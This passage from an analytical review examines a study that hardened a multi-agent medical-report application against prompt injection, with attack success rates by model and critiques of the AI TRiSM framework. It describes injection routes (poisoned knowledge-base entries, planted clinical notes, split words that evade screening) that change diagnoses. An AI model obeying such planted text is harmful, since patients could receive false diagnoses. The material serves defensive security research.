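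4. For a Covid-19 visit, an X-ray agent looks up the diagnoses of similar X-rays and runs Covid-Net, a small neural network that estimates the probability of infection. This agent has no access to the patient's personal details.
5. A document agent combines these results with a report template from an external MCP server and writes the report.
6. A further check examines the response.

A policy file on the server limits which tools each agent may call. The agents handle one request at a time and keep no conversation history.

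Splitting the work among several agents isn't enough by itself. Kearns also attacked a multi-agent version that still built its prompts in the browser. By injecting instructions into the agent that assigns the work, an attacker could retrieve patient data they had no right to see.

### From five principles to a list of controls

Kearns assigns each group of controls to one principle.

| Principle | Control | Threat | Tested? |
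|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Separate permissions and tools for each agent | Data leaks and misuse of tools | Yes, and the policy file logged the calls it blocked |
| Fairness | Less data in each prompt; screening for injection phrases | Injected or biased content | Yes, and the screening step logged its decisions |
| Reliability | Prompts built on the server | Users who edit requests or chat history | Yes, as part of the whole design |
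| Governance | Versioned agents without conversation history | Poisoned memory and untracked changes | Part of the design, but no attack targeted conversation memory |
| Trustworthiness | Logs of which agents and services contributed to a report | Invented explanations | No measurement of the logs' value |

Some of these pairs are natural. Permissions protect data, and versioning an agent is a normal part of governing it. Logs help explain how the application produced a report, though they could equally come under governance.

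Removing unnecessary data from a prompt fits poorly under fairness. Kearns argues that it belongs there because biased or injected content distorts the output. But almost any security control prevents some distortion, so this reasoning would put nearly all of them under fairness. Kearns took the principles from Gomstyn and Jonker's IBM explainer. *What is AI TRiSM?* describes fairness as reducing bias, with credit scoring and hiring as examples. Under that definition, the obvious test would be whether the reports are less accurate for some groups of patients, which the study didn't measure.

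Building prompts on the server could also count as data protection, which Gomstyn and Jonker define as guarding data against loss and corruption. They define reliability as working as required for a given period. An application that builds its prompts in the browser could meet that definition for years, as long as nobody attacked it.

The principles therefore don't determine the controls. A developer could sort known fixes under these headings, but would be unlikely to arrive at a screen for injection phrases by starting from the word "fairness". The pillars of Raza and colleagues fit the redesign better, since application security clearly covers most of it.

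### Results by model

Kearns ran the tests in June and July 2026 on five small, inexpensive models. Each model wrote 40 standard reports and 40 Covid-19 reports in each design, for a total of 800. Kearns also wrote 20 attacks of each of three kinds. All 60 ran against the baseline on every model, but only 40 could run against the redesign, which no longer had a prompt in the browser to edit, so there were 500 attack trials in total. An attack succeeded if the output differed from the normal output in the way the attacker intended.

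| Model | Knowledge-base poisoning, before and after | Data-field injection, before and after | Network injection, baseline only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20%, then 10% | 30%, then 15% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50%, then 15% | 40%, then 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20%, then 10% | 55%, then 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30%, then 10% | 35%, then 20% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35%, then 5% | 50%, then 35% | 60% |
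| All five | 31%, then 10% | 42%, then 25% | 59% |

Every model improved on both kinds of attack that could be repeated. The differences between models are much less meaningful, because a single attack accounts for five percentage points. On knowledge-base poisoning, Gemini's 5% represents one successful attack and Haiku's 10% represents two.

The redesigned server no longer accepts prompt text from the browser, so network injection is impossible whichever model the application uses. Kearns is therefore right not to report it as 0%. Data-field injection remains possible because users can still write in clinical fields.

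The other two kinds of attack gave 200 pairs of trials, each of which tested the same attack on the same model in both designs. The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had worked on the baseline and let through five that had failed on it. Kearns attributes those five to agents passing false information to one another. Each attack ran only once per model and design, so some of the five and some of the 43 may be due to chance.

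According to the paper's statistical test, chance alone would produce differences this large less than once in a thousand times for either kind of attack. The test treats the 100 trials of each kind as independent, but they are 20 attacks repeated on five models. The redesign fixed 22 knowledge-base trials, which could come from as few as five different attacks. The improvement is probably real, but the paper's margins of error understate the uncertainty about its size.

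### Accuracy, cost and speed

The redesign also raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%. A report counted as accurate if the agents called the right tools, filled in every mandatory field, invented nothing and gave the Covid-19 results correctly.

| Model | Accurate standard reports | Accurate Covid-19 reports | Change in median cost, standard and Covid-19 | Added median time, standard and Covid-19 |
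|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.5%, then 92.5% | 75%, then 87.5% | +16%, +14% | 13 s, 19 s |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 62.5%, then 75% | 60%, then 67.5% | +5%, +51% | 14 s, 54 s |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.5%, then 92.5% | 60%, then 80% | +6%, +6% | 11 s, 72 s |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80%, then 95% | 70%, then 97.5% | +6%, −3% | 7 s, 13 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85%, then 92.5% | 67.5%, then 85% | +14%, −3% | 22 s, 5 s |

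The extra cost is small. Even the 51% increase for GPT-4.1-nano is only about half a cent per report. The delay could matter more, because the agents run one after another and GPT-4.1-mini already took almost three minutes to write a Covid-19 report in the baseline.

Designs such as CaMeL usually reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, so a gain in accuracy is unusual. The most likely reason for the gain is that this application writes only two kinds of report. Its developer knows every step in advance, so fixing the steps removes no flexibility the agent needed.

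In an earlier version of the paper, Kearns attributed both gains to giving agents smaller tasks, which makes them harder to manipulate and less prone to mistakes. The figures for individual models don't support this well. GPT-4.1-nano had the largest fall in successful attacks of the two repeated kinds, but the smallest gain in accuracy.

### Most of the remaining attacks change the diagnosis

The average success rates don't show that the redesign was much less effective against attacks on the Covid-19 diagnosis in the report than against attacks with aims outside the report task, such as revealing records or calling unwanted tools. By the paper's counts, with 100 trials behind each rate, 73 attacks succeeded on the baseline (31% and 42%) and 35 on the redesign (10% and 25%). Successful attacks with outside aims fell from 26 to three, while those that changed the diagnosis fell from 47 to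 32.

| Attacker's goal | Trials per design | Successes on the baseline | Successes on the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the reported diagnosis | 80 | 47 (58.8%) | 32 (40.0%) |
| Something outside the report task | 120 | 26 (21.7%) | 3 (2.5%) |
| Total | 200 | 73 (36.5%) | 35 (17.5%) |

The redesign stopped almost nine in ten of the successful attacks outside the report task, but only about a third of those on the diagnosis. No attack on the redesign disclosed a patient's record, made an agent misuse a tool or replaced the report with the attacker's text.

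The overall rate depends on the mix of attacks that Kearns chose:

0.4 × 40.0% + 0.6 × 2.5% = 17.5%

A set of only diagnosis attacks would have given 40%, assuming the same results for each goal. An attacker who wants a hospital to miss an infection will use only those attacks, so 40% is the more relevant figure for that threat.

Limited permissions can't prevent such an attack, because the document agent has to read clinical notes and write a diagnosis. If a planted note says that a specialist has ruled out Covid-19, the agent can repeat it without calling a forbidden tool or reading data outside its permissions. The plan-then-execute pattern of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doesn't prevent it either, since hostile text can still change what the agent writes in a permitted step. For a medical diagnosis chatbot, they recommend context minimisation, which removes the user's words before the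 model answers. The document agent can't discard the clinical notes in the same way, because it needs them to write its report on the hospital visit.

Screening didn't help much either. It rejected two of the 20 data-field attacks, both generic commands to ignore earlier instructions. It missed attacks that split up suspicious words and attacks that read like clinical notes. It also didn't check text from the knowledge base, and ten attacks still succeeded that way.

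A success rate also doesn't show how badly a patient might be hurt. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) presents a public benchmark of medical prompt injection that grades each answer for clinical harm from 0 to 4. Its 9,697 items include 1,226 attacks. Across 13 models, a lower rate of moderate-or-worse harm didn't always come with a lower rate of severe harm. Kearns scored each attack only as a success or a failure, so the 32 altered diagnoses may include both dangerous errors and ones that any doctor would notice.

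### How far the results go

The study covers one application on one platform. One person wrote the attacks, ran them and scored the results, and also wrote the screening step's reference phrases and thresholds. Kearns acknowledges that relying on a single scorer who knew which design was being tested is a weakness. Many outcomes, such as whether a diagnosis changed, are easy to judge, but some data-field cases were borderline. For comparison, Lee and colleagues had two clinicians rate 300 answers, and their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

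Kearns works for AuraQ, a Mendix partner, but reports that AuraQ had no role in the study's design and that neither company funded it. For security reasons, the attack set is available only to verified researchers, so most readers can't check how hard the attacks were. None of the attacks were adapted to the finished defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better than these results suggest.

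Larger models might give different results, but size alone does not protect a model from prompt injection. *Vulnerability of large language models to prompt injection when providing medical advice*, published in JAMA Network Open, reports that even flagship commercial models were highly susceptible in a controlled simulation.

Kearns also sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the results, and some attacks had more than one goal. Moving two diagnosis attacks that had worked on every model into the other group would still leave a gap of 31% against 10%, but moving four such attacks would nearly close it. Another researcher should therefore repeat the sorting without seeing the results.

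For a developer, the study's biggest gap is that it doesn't show which controls to copy. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) criticises reliance on a single attack success rate because that figure doesn't distinguish a model that refuses an instruction from a program that blocks the resulting call. Kearns's logs are detailed enough to separate these cases in only a few of the 43 trials that the redesign fixed.

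| Control | Fixed trials it can account for |
|---|---|
| Screening for injection phrases | At most 6 |
| Policy file | 6 |
| Response check, server-built prompts, divided data or the models themselves | 31, with no way to separate them |

Kearns proposes next testing a hardened single agent that would do all the work, with the same server-built prompts and checks as the redesign. If it resisted attacks as well as the redesign did, a hospital could have the same security without the extra delay or the risk of agents misleading one another.

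### Did AI TRiSM cause the improvement?

The evidence that this redesign helped is fairly good, but it doesn't show whether AI TRiSM caused the improvement. Kearns compared an insecure application with a more secure one, and did not test TRiSM against another way of finding the same faults.

Following ordinary security advice would have exposed the worst of these flaws. Mendix's *Handling Security Findings Related to Data Exposure* warns that "Nothing that happens on the client can be considered secure", so it puts security on the server. Following this rule, which applies to any web application with or without AI, would have prevented all 59 of the successful network injection attacks on the baseline, which made up 45% of the 132 attacks that succeeded.

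Other parts of the redesign are just as familiar. Mendix's *Implement Best Practices for App Security* tells developers to give no access by default and to stop users from changing values that the system should determine. Extending these rules to an agent leads to separate permissions and a policy file. The control most specific to language models was the screen for injection phrases, which accounts for at most six of the 43 fixed trials.

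The best defence of TRiSM is that the application had this fault even though the advice already existed. Kearns started from an existing way of connecting applications to language models, which had few safeguards. The application's database had access rules for people, but the model's prompts bypassed them. An organisation is more likely to notice this if it has to list its AI systems, decide what data each one may use and name someone responsible. On this view, the framework's contribution is to get known controls applied where developers have forgotten them.

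Gartner (2023) similarly called AI TRiSM a "team sport" that no single department can lead, involving legal, compliance, IT and data staff, and put an inventory of the company's AI first among its recommended actions. Kearns's study could not test this benefit, because one person applied the framework to one application already known to be insecure, with no inventory to compile or other departments to persuade.

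Gartner counts traditional technology protection as part of AI TRiSM, so ordinary security engineering belongs to the framework. This makes the claim that TRiSM improves security almost impossible to test, because any control that works can count as TRiSM.

The reply is plausible, since many security failures come from ignoring well-known rules, but it needs evidence. ITPro's *Gartner urges CISOs to adopt new forms of trust and risk management* reports Gartner's best-known figure, that companies using TRiSM could gain up to 50% in AI adoption, business goals and user satisfaction, but this doesn't measure resistance to attacks.

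A fair test would give several equally experienced teams the same insecure application and the same amount of time. Some would use TRiSM, some the OWASP lists and some only Mendix's documentation. Outside testers would then attack every version. If the TRiSM teams did no better, companies could still use the framework to organise their work, but they would have no reason to expect it to make software safer than a free checklist would. Until someone runs such a test, the study is best read as evidence for server-built prompts and limited access, which Kearns applied under the TRiSM label.

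### Keeping clinical values away from the model

In the redesign, Covid-Net's estimate and the diagnoses of similar X-rays reach the report through the document agent, so planted text can persuade the agent to write something else. Kearns proposes that ordinary code should insert these values after the model has finished writing. In simplified form:

```
report.text              = document_agent(notes, template)
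report.covid_probability = covid_net(xray)
report.similar_diagnoses = look_up_labels(similar_xrays)
if report.text disagrees with these values:
    hold the report for a doctor
```

The model can still write that the patient is healthy, but it can't replace the number from Covid-Net, and the last two lines reveal an otherwise hidden error by showing the disagreement. Kearns compares this with CaMeL. The dual-LLM pattern is a close precedent because ordinary software inserts the stored values there too. The shop's program already does something similar when it takes a refund's price from the order instead of from the model.

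Kearns hasn't tested the proposal. The inserted value will be wrong whenever the classifier is wrong. In *Analysing Environmental Efficiency in AI for X-Ray Diagnosis*, Kearns (2025) measured Covid-Net's accuracy at 95.5% in a Mendix application, so it was wrong on about one X-ray in 22. If an attacker changes the stored diagnoses of similar X-rays, the code will copy the false diagnoses into the report. The proposal also doesn't protect the recommended treatment, which the model writes when the doctor leaves it blank.

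The comparison in the last two lines is the hard part. Code can compare two numbers, but deciding whether a paragraph contradicts a probability of 0.93 may require another language model. A test should therefore count how many altered reports the check catches and how many correct ones it delays.

### Later work on medical agents

No replication of Kearns's study seems to have appeared. In the closest later work, *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested two systems in which several medical agents discuss a case before deciding. They added one misleading passage to each record and counted how often a correct answer changed to the attacker's.

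Using several agents didn't reliably make attacks less successful. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, attacks succeeded in 28.7% of cases against a single model and in 26.8% and 21.7% against the two multi-agent systems. With Llama-3.3-70B, they succeeded in 52.2% of cases against a single model and 60.9% against the one multi-agent system tested. The agents all read the same planted text, so most made the same mistake and voting couldn't correct it. Kearns's agents divide up the data instead of voting, so these results don't contradict the study, but they are another reason to test the hardened single agent.

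Sakib and colleagues also found that a model which had followed a planted passage would reject it 84–89% of the time when asked to check it separately against the patient's findings. They built a defence on this:

1. A small model sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. A larger model checks whether any judgement supports the system's decision. If none does, the decision stands.
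3. Otherwise, the larger model compares each judgement with the findings alone.
4. The program removes unsupported judgements, and the system decides again.

On one set of exam questions, this reduced the attack success rate to 4–7%, compared with 10–24% for the best existing defence. The checks cost about $2 per 1,000 records. Unless the findings are separated first, the planted text can serve as evidence for itself. Without that step, a note claiming expert consensus succeeded in 33–40% of cases instead of 10%.

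The defence is weaker against an attacker who can see each answer and rewrite the passage up to five times. Such attackers still succeeded in 27–35% of cases. The defence also removes some correct advice. When a record contained a true expert note, one system answered 98% of questions correctly without the defence and 93% with it.

This method could help with the comparison that Kearns leaves open. Covid-Net's estimate would be one of the findings that the checking model compares with the report's diagnosis. Neither approach would detect a false laboratory value, because neither checks whether the findings are correct. The hospital has to protect those values where staff and machines enter them.
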